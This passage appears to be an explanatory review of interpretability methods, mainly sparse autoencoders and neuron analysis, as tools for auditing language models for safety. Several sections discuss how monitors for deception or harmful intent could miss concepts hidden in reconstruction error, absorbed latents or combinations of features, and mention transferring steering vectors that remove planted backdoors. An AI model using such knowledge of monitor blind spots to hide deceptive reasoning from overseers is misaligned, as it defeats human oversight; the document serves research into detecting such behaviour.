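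However, people can find a common thread in almost any set of examples. In *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Dean Ball imagines a neuron that responds to sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and warships, all of which turn out to come from Italy. This explanation would be convincing if the neuron also responded to Italian tiles but not to similar Spanish ones. Without such a test on new examples, a label may only summarise the examples that suggested it.

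Other methods divide the same kind of activity more finely. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that breaks explanations of a neuron's activity into single testable conditions and sorts these into clusters. Without its refinement step, the system found about five clusters per neuron at layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B. Because it looks for multiple meanings, it may split what Cammarata would call one job with offshoots.

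Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of his examples still look polysemantic. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes him as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Cammarata has since revised the essay. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he clarified on 30 October that the neuron does detect cats and cars, and that they have the V shape in common.

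### Clean neurons in a crowded stream

Even if most neurons respond to a single feature, the residual stream may still be in superposition. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons that all write to a 1,600-dimensional stream, or 192 neurons per dimension. If most of these neurons have distinct functions and write along different directions, those directions must overlap.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the MLP neurons of a typical well-trained model near its full capacity. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably use more capacity than superposition saved. She also cites a method that breaks a model's weights into components, which found fewer active MLP components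 than neurons.

Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, also expects researchers to need several tools. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he describes MLPs as already fairly sparse and tractable but expects the residual stream and attention to need their own methods. Most probes and many sparse autoencoders read the residual stream, so Cammarata's findings about neurons don't make these tools unnecessary.

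### What would change for safety plans

If Cammarata is right, the main benefit to auditors is uniqueness. Neurons are part of the model, so two auditors of the same model examine the same neurons, whatever random seeds they use, though they may still disagree about labels. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error, because together they are the whole output of the MLP's nonlinear step. For full coverage, auditors would still have to explain every neuron, along with attention and the connections between layers.

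That is still a large task. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million MLP neurons, and so about 3.3 million poles. Two to 4 per cent of those is roughly 65,000 to 130,000, and any of them could hide a danger that a developer is trying to rule out. Cammarata expects the work to get easier as the map fills in, because each explained neuron constrains the explanations of its neighbours, and he thinks AI agents could run the experiments at scale. He also suggests that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but he calls that highly speculative.

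A monitor for deception would benefit less. Cammarata finds that larger models learn narrower neurons, such as one that tracks a sense of righteousness when a bargain turns out better than the expensive alternative. He expects deceptive behaviour to be made up of many such parts, and thinks it may be easier to map the whole network than to isolate "deception" directly. The monitor would then have to recognise combinations of these parts. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda worries that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Correctly labelling every neuron on its own would not reveal what the two do together.

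Clean neurons would not make readouts stable either. By Cammarata's own account, neurons acquire new meanings as training continues, so a label that was correct before fine-tuning may be incomplete afterwards.

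## What sparse dictionaries leave unexplained

A layer's neurons together make up its whole output, but a sparse autoencoder only approximates the activations it reconstructs. An auditor who reads the list of latents therefore misses the difference between an activation x and its reconstruction x̂. Coverage fails if that difference has much effect on behaviour. The same dictionary can look nearly complete or badly incomplete, depending on how researchers measure the difference.

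### Measuring the shortfall

Unexplained variance compares the reconstruction error with how much activations vary in the first place. If x̄ is the average activation and E stands for an average over many tokens,

unexplained variance = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

A perfect dictionary scores 0, and one that always returns the average activation scores 1.

The fraction of variance unexplained treats all directions alike, whether or not the model uses them. Suppose 99 per cent of the variance lies in directions that later layers ignore, and the other 1 per cent determines the model's answers. A dictionary that rebuilt only the ignored directions would leave 1 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 99 per cent for one that rebuilt only the useful directions, even though only the second would preserve the model's behaviour.

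Researchers therefore also run the model with the reconstruction in place of the real activation and measure its loss, which is higher the less probability the model gives to the tokens that actually come next. They compare this loss, L(x̂), with the normal loss L(x) and with the loss L(0) when they set the activation to zero:

loss recovered = (L(0) − L(x̂)) / (L(0) − L(x))

Setting the activation to zero does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, prefer to express the damage as wasted training:

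compute equivalent = (compute needed to train a model to loss L(x̂)) / (compute used to train the original model)

Gao and colleagues reported that their largest dictionary for GPT-4 scored 98.2 per cent on loss recovered but only 10 per cent on compute equivalent. An example with invented losses shows how the two scores can differ so much. Suppose the normal loss is 2.0, the loss with the activation set to zero is 12.0, and the loss with the activation replaced by its reconstruction is 2.18. Loss recovered is then 9.82/10, or 98.2 per cent. But loss falls slowly as compute grows, and if getting from 2.18 to 2.0 takes ten times the training compute, the compute equivalent is 10 per cent.

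Even perfect reconstruction would not show that a dictionary is legible. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary with one active latent at a time could give every possible activation its own latent. Such a dictionary would reconstruct every activation without explaining any of them.

### The dictionaries for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet

OpenAI researchers trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens, taken from a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. Replacing the activations at that layer with the dictionary's reconstructions reduced GPT-4's performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

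Gao and colleagues also fitted a formula for unexplained variance as a function of the number of latents and the number k active at once. For 16 million latents with 128 active, it gives about 23 per cent. Most of that comes from a term that doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary:

0.27 × k^(−0.085)

At k = 128 the constant term is about 0.18, so if the formula is right, about 18 per cent of the variance would remain unexplained however large the dictionary. Doubling k to 256 only lowers this to about 17 per cent. The formula extrapolates from the dictionaries the researchers trained, and they were surprised to need the constant term at all. They suggest that activations may contain unstructured noise, which might not matter to an auditor. Another possible cause is curved features, which a dictionary can only approximate with many latents.

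Some of the variance that a dictionary reconstructs is also hard to interpret. Gao and colleagues found that many of the latents' activations, especially in GPT-4, did not fit a single meaning. To test how well GPT-2 would work on explanations alone, they replaced the latents' true values with values predicted from short text patterns. The model did better than it did with explanations based only on pairs of neighbouring tokens, but that is a weak baseline. They also found that, with the number of active latents (k) held fixed, larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, so the job gets harder as models improve.

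Anthropic trained a larger dictionary in the same year. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and each dictionary left at most 35 per cent of the variance unexplained. In the largest dictionary, about 65 per cent of the latents were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Only 7 per cent were dead in the GPT-4 dictionary.

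If the 30 million features that Amodei cited come from Anthropic's largest dictionary, only about 12 million of them were in use. That is about 1 per cent of his guess of a billion concepts.

Templeton and colleagues also searched for latents for particular concepts they expected to find. Sonnet could name every London borough, but they found latents for only about 60 per cent of them. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mainly on how often it appeared in text. A dictionary was more likely than not to include a concept whose frequency was at least about one over the number of latents in use. By that rule, a dictionary would need roughly a billion latents in use to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, about 80 times as many as their largest dictionary had.

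A sparse dictionary can capture a concept without a separate latent for it, because several latents can identify the concept together. For example, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would jointly pick out New York City. An auditor who searched the latents' labels for a dangerous concept could therefore miss it if only a combination of latents represented it.

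*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* warns that naming a latent after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security, because most of the text that activates the Golden Gate Bridge latent has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that weak activations are less specific, but argue that strong ones have the most influence on behaviour. They had more difficulty measuring how often a concept appears without activating its latent. A monitor that looks for deception depends on that rate being low.

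In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial data from features they had chosen, so that they could count how many an autoencoder found. It recovered 9 per cent of them. The task may be harder on artificial data than on real activations, but researchers cannot do the same count on a real model because nobody knows its true features. Barez and colleagues still list incompleteness among the field's open problems.

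### What the error consists of

If the residual contained only features that a dictionary had not yet learned, larger dictionaries would eventually capture them. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by studying the residual itself. They used published dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and for Llama 3.1 8B. For each dictionary, they fitted a matrix B that predicts the residual from the activation as accurately as possible. This splits every activation into three parts:

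x = x̂ + Bx + n

The part Bx is the linear error, and n is the nonlinear error that no matrix could predict.

A missing feature should show up mainly in the linear error. If the dictionary lacks a feature whose direction a has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others, the residual contains (a·x)a, which a matrix can compute exactly from the activation x. Other faults produce nonlinear error. Suppose a latent outputs zero when its feature's strength is below 0.5 and the correct strength otherwise. The error grows with the true strength up to 0.5 and then drops to zero, which no linear function of the activation can reproduce.

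The matrix predicted between 15 and 72 per cent of the residual's variation, depending on the dictionary. A linear probe predicted 70 to 95 per cent of the variation in the residual's squared length. Larger dictionaries also tended to have large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. The predicted error pointed in a substantially different direction from the activation, so the matrix was not merely correcting the length of the reconstructions, which were about 10 per cent too short.

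In the middle layers, with the number of active latents held fixed, the linear error shrank as dictionaries grew, while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant across a wide range of sizes. If this trend continues, a much larger dictionary will still have about as much nonlinear error and, according to the fitted curve, some linear error. The trend was less clear in the other layers tested, where the nonlinear error fell somewhat and there were fewer dictionaries to compare.

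Engels and colleagues added the linear and nonlinear parts of the residual back to the reconstruction, one at a time, and ran the model. Each part reduced the loss roughly in proportion to its size, so the nonlinear error is not harmless noise. They also trained new autoencoders on each part separately, using a dictionary for which the two parts were about equally large. The new autoencoders left 59 per cent of the nonlinear error and 54 per cent of the linear error unexplained. Latents trained on the nonlinear error also scored about five percentage points lower on an automatic test of interpretability. These differences are in the direction expected if the nonlinear error contained fewer unlearned features, but they are small, and the linear error was also hard to decompose.

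The encoder may be one source of the error, because it has to choose a few latents in a single step. Engels and colleagues replaced it with a slower search for the best combination of latents from the same dictionary. This reduced total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent but hardly changed the nonlinear error. Dictionaries from earlier parts of the model explained at most about 10 per cent of the residual. Allowing more latents to be active reduced the nonlinear error, but it also gave the auditor more latents to read for every token.

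### A small concept in a large residual

Suppose a dictionary leaves 10 per cent of the variance unexplained, and a dangerous concept accounts for 0.1 per cent. The unexplained variance could contain a hundred concepts of that size. Two dictionaries that differ only in whether they capture the concept would leave 10.0 and 10.1 per cent unexplained, and nobody would notice the difference.

Measuring the loss has the same weakness, because the loss is averaged over ordinary text. If the concept matters on one token in 100,000 and omitting it raises the loss there by 5, the average loss rises by 0.00005. In the earlier example, the reconstruction raised the loss by 0.18, which is 3,600 times that increase.

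Yet the concept could be easy to find for someone who knew what to look for. If the rest of the residual were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, each direction would hold about 0.0024 per cent of the variance, and the concept's direction about 40 times that. A probe trained on the residual with labelled examples could probably detect the concept. An auditor relying on the dictionary to suggest what to look for would have no such examples.

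Researchers can test a dictionary more directly if they have a model whose bad behaviour they can trigger at will. They can replace the activation with the dictionary's reconstruction and see whether the model still misbehaves. If it stops, the behaviour depended on something in the residual, the part of the activation that the reconstruction leaves out. This would be a sensible check on the model organisms in a safety case, but researchers cannot apply it to a behaviour that nobody has yet triggered.

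### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test of whether dictionaries help with a practical safety task. The task was to use probes to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests that used a jailbreak. The test also included harmless requests about harmful text, such as an instruction to count its words. Because alarming words appeared in both groups, the probes had to distinguish requests by what the user wanted.

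The team trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks and harmless wrappers that the probes had not seen. The baseline was an ordinary linear probe on the full activation. They expected dictionary probes to do better on the new prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents would be less able to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

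The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. A probe using a single latent could not fit the training data. With about 20 latents, a probe could fit the training data and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the new prompts.

The team considered whether the dictionary had been trained on too little dialogue, since its training text contained no replies written by the model. Further training on chat data closed about half the gap. This fits Templeton and colleagues' finding that dictionaries learn what is common in their training data, but the other half remains unexplained.

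In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) asked the more lenient question of whether dictionaries add anything to a set of simpler methods. Probes on latents sometimes beat the baselines on individual data sets, but adding them to a combination of baselines did not consistently improve results. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the team criticises the field for judging dictionaries by reconstruction error and loss, since improving either may not help with any real task.

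Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who discussed the DeepMind results with the team online, thinks such experiments test the wrong thing. He argues that even if a dictionary decomposed activations perfectly, a probe on a few of its latents might generalise no better than an ordinary probe, because using fewer inputs may not make a classifier better at this task. Another commenter added that the model's concept may differ slightly from the benchmark's, in which case a probe trained on the benchmark's labels would beat a latent that faithfully represented the model's concept.

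These are good objections to the comparisons with one latent or 20, but they don't apply to another test the DeepMind team ran. The team trained linear probes on the dictionary's whole reconstruction, with no limit on the number of latents. On the new prompts, these probes were also significantly worse than probes on the original activation. If the dictionary were perfect, x̂ would equal x and the two probes would be equally accurate, so some of the information about harmful intent was probably in the residual. Smith and colleagues draw the same conclusion, although they leave open whether the model has a single concept of harmful intent for a latent to match.

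### Looking for the unexpected

Many defenders of dictionaries now argue mainly that dictionaries can discover unexpected concepts, for which nobody has the labels to train a probe, and some of the evidence is good. Templeton and colleagues found a latent in Sonnet that became active on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It also responded to division by zero and to invalid inputs. When they forced it to a high value on correct code, Sonnet predicted an error message. When they forced it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, Sonnet predicted the output of the code without the bug. They had no labelled examples of this category when they trained the dictionary. Researchers studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters also made little progress with probes until latents pointed them to the right quantities.

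The DeepMind team had a more modest success when its probes on latents revealed that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed the difference before running the main comparison. It thinks it could have found the problem without a dictionary, given more time. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise found that simple baselines could do about as well as dictionaries at spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality data.

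Marks sees more value in cases where people know the problem but lack the data to isolate it. He and his colleagues had a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies, relying partly on gender. They identified the latents related to gender and removed the influence of those latents without any examples that separated gender from profession. A similar method might help distinguish a model that reports what it believes from one that reports what its overseer believes. Marks concedes that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, which makes the result less impressive. Another participant doubted that the problem would often arise in practice, because developers could put the same effort into collecting better data.

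Marks never relied on getting an exhaustive account of a model, and he accepts that people who saw dictionaries as a step towards enumerative safety are right to be disappointed. A dictionary used for discovery should be judged by whether it finds things that methods requiring fewer resources miss. A participant in the same discussion pointed out that it was still unclear whether dictionaries do this, and that techniques which need no access to a model's internals avoid the large amount of resources needed to train a dictionary first.

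## Whether the same features reappear across dictionaries, models and scales

An unexpected finding from a dictionary may be due to luck. Training starts from random numbers, and a second dictionary that started from different ones might not contain the latent that led to the finding. Uniqueness is the claim that the second dictionary would contain it. Auditors would also like their findings to hold for later models, which are usually larger.

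### Two dictionaries for one model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two sparse autoencoders on one MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

Latents have no natural order, so latent 5 in one dictionary might correspond to latent 20,000 in the other. Paulo and Belrose paired them with the Hungarian algorithm, which matches latents one to one so that the average cosine similarity of the pairs is as high as possible. They did this once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, each time with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this rule, the dictionaries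 shared 42 per cent of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents per dictionary, the figure was 30 per cent.

Random directions in thousands of dimensions almost never reach a cosine of 0.7, so very few of these matches are due to chance. But two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are 46 degrees apart, so some shared latents may resemble each other only loosely.

Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched latents slowly. With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one had no match in the other eight, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. Many unmatched latents were interpretable. For example, one dictionary had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of longer words.

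Features matched less often across seeds in larger dictionaries, so a developer who enlarges a dictionary to capture rare concepts also makes its contents depend more on the seed.

### What changes from seed to seed

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents on the residual stream of GPT-2. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. About 52 per cent of latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other dictionaries, while about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. On average, a latent reappeared in three-quarters of them. Agreement was higher than Paulo and Belrose found, but the dictionaries were smaller, the activations came from a different model and a different part of the layer, and the encoder directions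 didn't have to match.

The unstable latents were active less often and mostly responded to surface patterns. The word "substring" occurred in 39 per cent of their automatic explanations, compared with 11 per cent for stable latents. Deleting stable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. These effects are averages, so an auditor still can't ignore the unstable latents.

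Unstable latents from one seed occupied nearly the same lower-dimensional region of activation space as those from another, as if each run had chosen different axes for the same region, so they are not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features pointed in general directions and another 20 all lay in one plane. The dictionaries recovered the 80 almost every time. They also found the plane, but a latent within it reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Circles such as the days of the week could cause the same instability, since a dictionary can start dividing a circle anywhere. The experiment shows that this mechanism can produce unstable latents, but not that it accounts for all of them in real models.

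### Attempts to make dictionaries agree

Xiangchen Song and others are more optimistic in a different *Position* paper, published in 2025. They measure agreement by the average cosine similarity between features under the best one-to-one pairing, and report about 0.80 for top-k dictionaries on language-model activations. However, there can be a lot of disagreement even at that average, which would also result if 60 per cent of pairs matched perfectly and the rest had a cosine of 0.5.

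They also give a theoretical reason to expect agreement. Suppose two dictionaries of m latents both reconstruct the data perfectly with at most k active at a time, and no two sparse combinations of latents produce the same activation. Then a suitable set of

k × C(m, k)²

examples forces the dictionaries to be identical, apart from the order and scale of their latents. Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from m. In their artificial test, with m = 16 and k = 3, the formula gives 940,800 examples, and 50,000 were enough for an average cosine of 0.97 with the true features. For a dictionary like those of Gerasimov and colleagues, with 16,384 latents and 64 active, it gives about 10³⁶³. Real dictionaries also never reconstruct activations perfectly, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will agree.

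More training data makes a dictionary's latents more stable, but the usual scores are a poor guide to how much data is needed. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on small samples with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens from Gemma-2-2B. A dictionary trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference, but only 2 per cent of its latents strictly matched the reference's. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent matched. A team that stopped training when reconstruction stopped improving would therefore stop long before the latents settled. Training indefinitely would not solve the problem either, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable share levelled off at about 8 per cent by 10 billion tokens.

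The choice of method matters more. On GPT-2, a ReLU autoencoder with a sparsity penalty had only 0.3 per cent unstable latents, but it left 17 per cent of the variance unexplained, while a top-k autoencoder with about as many active latents left 11 per cent. Gerasimov and colleagues partly avoided this trade-off by pooling latents from several runs, keeping those most likely to recur and briefly training a new dictionary from them. The new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one, but the method required several training runs.

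Some apparent agreement comes from the experimental set-up. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) re-examines archetypal autoencoders, which restrict the directions a dictionary can learn and had seemed much more stable. The runs in the original comparison all started from the same decoder, so their agreement couldn't show that the restriction helped. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Google DeepMind's published dictionaries for Gemma 2, which all started from one seed. Studies that matched latents across layers in that collection may have found more agreement than independent dictionaries would show. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that changing the training method improved agreement between seeds on Gemma 2 2B, for both ReLU and top-k dictionaries.

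### Splitting, absorption and latents inside latents

Dictionaries of different sizes disagree in more systematic ways. One is splitting, where a single latent in a smaller dictionary becomes several in a larger one. The "scientist" latent, for example, split into latents for individual scientists. Barez and colleagues describe a case where splitting makes the larger dictionary easier to read, because a latent for "bank" splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks. But splitting can also produce latents that merely detect particular words.

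Absorption is more dangerous for a monitor, because it leaves gaps that a latent's label doesn't show. David Chanin and others named the problem in *A is for Absorption* (2024). Suppose a dictionary has a latent for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short". But "short" always starts with S, so training can use one fewer active latent by adding some of the S direction to the "short" latent and leaving the general one inactive. The reconstruction is just as good, but the general latent now misses a word it should detect.

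If flattery had its own latent, a latent for deception might fail in the same way, staying inactive whenever the deception took the form of flattery. An auditor who checked only the texts on which the deception latent was active would miss these errors, because they all occur in texts on which it was inactive. Researchers can detect absorption by comparing the latent with a linear probe for the same concept, but that requires labelled examples, which dictionaries were supposed to make unnecessary.

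*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) tested whether any dictionary size gives the right list of features. One test moved latents from a large dictionary into a smaller one. Some could replace similar latents already there, but others improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been incomplete. The other test trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first, to see whether the first one's latents could be split into parts. A latent for Einstein split into scientist, Germany and famous person.

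The small dictionary therefore lacks some concepts, and the large one contains latents that can be rebuilt from smaller parts. The model might still have a feature for Einstein, because it might use that direction as a unit even though the direction is close to a sum of others. Only an intervention on the model could show whether it does, since the second autoencoder is trained only on the dictionary.

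### Why training allows it

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what training can guarantee if linearity and sparsity both hold. Even when features are so sparse that they almost always appear one at a time, a dictionary can reach zero reconstruction error without finding the true features.

A small example shows how. Let texts about whales have the activation (1, 0) and texts about tax have (0, 1). Latent A reads the sum of the two entries. Latent B reads the first entry minus the second and replaces negative results with zero. On a whale text both latents have the value 1, and on a tax text only A is active. If A writes (0, 1) and B writes (1, −1), the dictionary rebuilds both activations exactly:

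- whales: (0, 1) + (1, −1) = (1, 0)
- tax: (0, 1)

Yet A is active on both topics, and no latent writes the whale direction. Allowing only one latent to be active at a time would rule out this solution. But Tang and colleagues show that dictionaries with more latents than features generally have many perfect solutions, only some of which recover the features.

Training can also get stuck in a bad solution, called a spurious minimum. Suppose the dictionary has the same two topics but at most one active latent. Latent A reads the sum of the entries and writes (0.5, 0.5), while latent B reads nothing and is never active. The dictionary rebuilds both topics as (0.5, 0.5), so the squared error is 0.5 for each. Given A's readings, the best vector it can write is the average of the two topics, which is (0.5, 0.5). Given that vector, A's readings are also the best possible. B could remove the error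 by taking over one of the topics, but it gets no training signal because it is never active. This helps explain why researchers have had some success restarting inactive latents from new values.

Tang and colleagues' remedy, feature anchoring, ties some latents to directions researchers already know. It improved recovery in their tests, but it gives an auditor little help in finding concepts nobody has thought to look for.

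Even the overlap between latents depends partly on the tool used. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) measures how much two latents interact by multiplying the overlap of their directions, how often they are active together, and how strongly they activate when they are. Two latents can therefore overlap heavily without interacting if they are never active together.

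They then derive how the encoder's design affects the overlap. Suppose two active latents both have strength 1 and their directions have a cosine of 0.3. If each latent must read along the direction it writes, its reading is 1 + 0.3 = 1.3, which is 0.3 too high. If the encoder has no other way to correct this, the error can be removed only by pushing the two directions towards a right angle. The directions can stay overlapped if the encoder can subtract a constant of 0.3, divide the reading by 1.3, or use a separate reading direction at right angles to the other latent's writing direction. The derivation assumes that the set of active latents stays fixed, but autoencoders trained on Pythia 160M followed the predicted pattern. Two teams with different encoders could therefore disagree about how separate two concepts are in the same model.

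Architecture also affects which features a dictionary finds. Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 features. When all the features were equally common, a top-k autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while BatchTopK, which limits active latents across a batch of examples instead of for each one, recovered only three features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, top-k recovered 43 per cent and the three other designs between 7 and 9 per cent. The artificial features were independent and the researchers set k to the true average number active, but an auditor cannot count on either condition. On real activations, however, Paulo and Belrose found that top-k agrees less between seeds than the ReLU design.

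### Interpretable latents in an untrained model

Researchers often defend a dictionary by showing that its latents have good explanations. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested that defence on models that had learned nothing. They replaced the weights of Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with random numbers of similar size and trained dictionaries on the resulting activations. Another language model then wrote an explanation for each sampled latent and used it to predict where the latent would be active.

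In many settings, the explanations scored about as well for models with random weights as for trained ones, especially at larger sizes. As a control, the researchers fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, and the scores fell to near chance. The test can therefore detect a complete lack of structure, but a good score doesn't show that the model has learned anything.

The likely reason is that text itself has structure. A random network still gives the same token a similar activation each time, so a dictionary can find a latent for the word "lion" in a model that has learned nothing about lions. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those from trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. In their view, a dictionary for a random model may accurately describe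 the simple things that model does. A high score shows that an explanation predicts a latent's activity, but an auditor needs other evidence that the latent reflects something the model learned.

In 2023, by contrast, Anthropic researchers found that explanation scores did separate trained one-layer transformers from random ones. This is compatible with the later result, since Heap and colleagues also saw a clearer gap in their smallest models.

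Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their seed test on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of latents that reappeared across seeds fell sharply, although the latents' explanations could still score well. At least in this model, agreement between seeds therefore distinguished trained weights from random ones when explanation scores did not. An auditor could use this agreement to discard latents that are unlikely to mean much, at the risk of discarding a rare meaningful one.

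Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the model. In one version, each latent's direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Across their tests, such baselines came close to ordinary dictionaries on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting a concept with few latents (0.69 against 0.72) and on targeted edits to the model (0.73 against 0.72). The restriction still left these latents plenty of room to learn. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to the start, whereas a random direction in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. But if a test barely separates these latents from unrestricted ones, a good score on it can't show that a dictionary found the model's own features. Auditors also can't rely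 on the scores to check one another, at least for image models, where Chiaburu and colleagues found that standard interpretability measures did not correlate.

### Why different models might share concepts

Different models may share features even if two dictionaries for one model disagree, because a dictionary can be unstable when the model is not. Some researchers also have reasons to think that capable models end up with similar concepts.

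John Wentworth's version is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which he set out in 2021. Consider a box of gas. Someone far away who wants to predict its effects has no use for the position of each molecule, because nearly everything that matters at a distance depends on a few numbers such as temperature and pressure. If X is the full state of the gas, s(X) is that summary and Y is something far away, then

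P(Y | X) ≈ P(Y | s(X))

Wentworth hypothesizes that most of the world allows such short summaries, that human concepts largely correspond to them, and that a wide range of learning systems will find the same ones because they are useful for prediction. If so, a capable AI would have a concept of a tree close to the human one. His plan to replace a model's goal depends on this.

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed the programme in 2023 and argued that its theorems did not support several of its main claims. The gas example is also a favourable one, because physics fixes which summary of a gas predicts distant events. It is less clear that one summary of a person's conduct separates deception from tact. Two models could both predict people well but disagree about which conduct counts as deception.

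### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola, 2024) makes the related proposal that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when the networks train on different kinds of data. The paper suggests three reasons: fewer representations work for a network that must solve more tasks, larger networks are more likely to find a common solution, and training favours simple solutions.

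Two models' activations have different coordinates and often different lengths, so they can't be compared entry by entry. Huh and colleagues compare neighbours instead. They give both models the same items, find the k items closest to each item in each model, and count how many of the neighbours are the same:

score = average over items of (number of shared neighbours) / k

Comparisons between a language model and an image model use pictures with captions as the items. Stronger image models agreed more with one another, and stronger language models agreed more with image models. The highest score between language and images was only about 0.16, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01 if there were 1,000 items, so the agreement is above chance but far from complete. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a substantial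 difference.

Later work suggests that the models share only coarse structure. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić, 2026) found that larger networks can get higher similarity scores because of their size alone. Correcting for this, by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data, mostly removed the apparent convergence on measures of overall geometry. The models still agreed about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart they are. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Sophia Koepke and others, 2026) found that agreement fell substantially when the search for neighbours covered millions of items instead of about a thousand. In a small collection, the nearest picture to a beagle may be any other dog, so two models can agree without sharing finer distinctions.

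A more basic limitation for an auditor is that the score wouldn't change if every activation in one model were rotated in the same way, because the distances between activations would stay the same. The directions the auditor had recorded would then be wrong.

### Carrying findings to a larger model

If two models share much of their geometry, researchers may be able to learn a translation between them. They run both models on the same texts and fit a matrix A and a constant b so that

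y ≈ Ax + b

where x is the smaller model's activation and y the larger model's. A steering vector v in the smaller model then becomes Av in the larger one. A probe needs a translation in the other direction, because it has to convert the larger model's activations into ones it can read.

Alan Chen, Jack Merullo and colleagues used this method in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025). Probes and steering vectors kept much of their effectiveness when translated between models of different sizes. The researchers also translated sparse autoencoders and used them as starting points for training on the larger model, which could halve the compute needed. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025), Narmeen Oozeer and colleagues used learned translations between models in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families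 to transfer steering vectors for refusing harmful requests and for removing planted backdoors.

A study of dictionaries by Michael Lan and others, cited by Ghosh and colleagues, also found similar feature spaces in different language models, even though individual dictionaries vary with the seed. The study compared the overall arrangement of the latents, which can be similar even when many latents have no exact counterpart.

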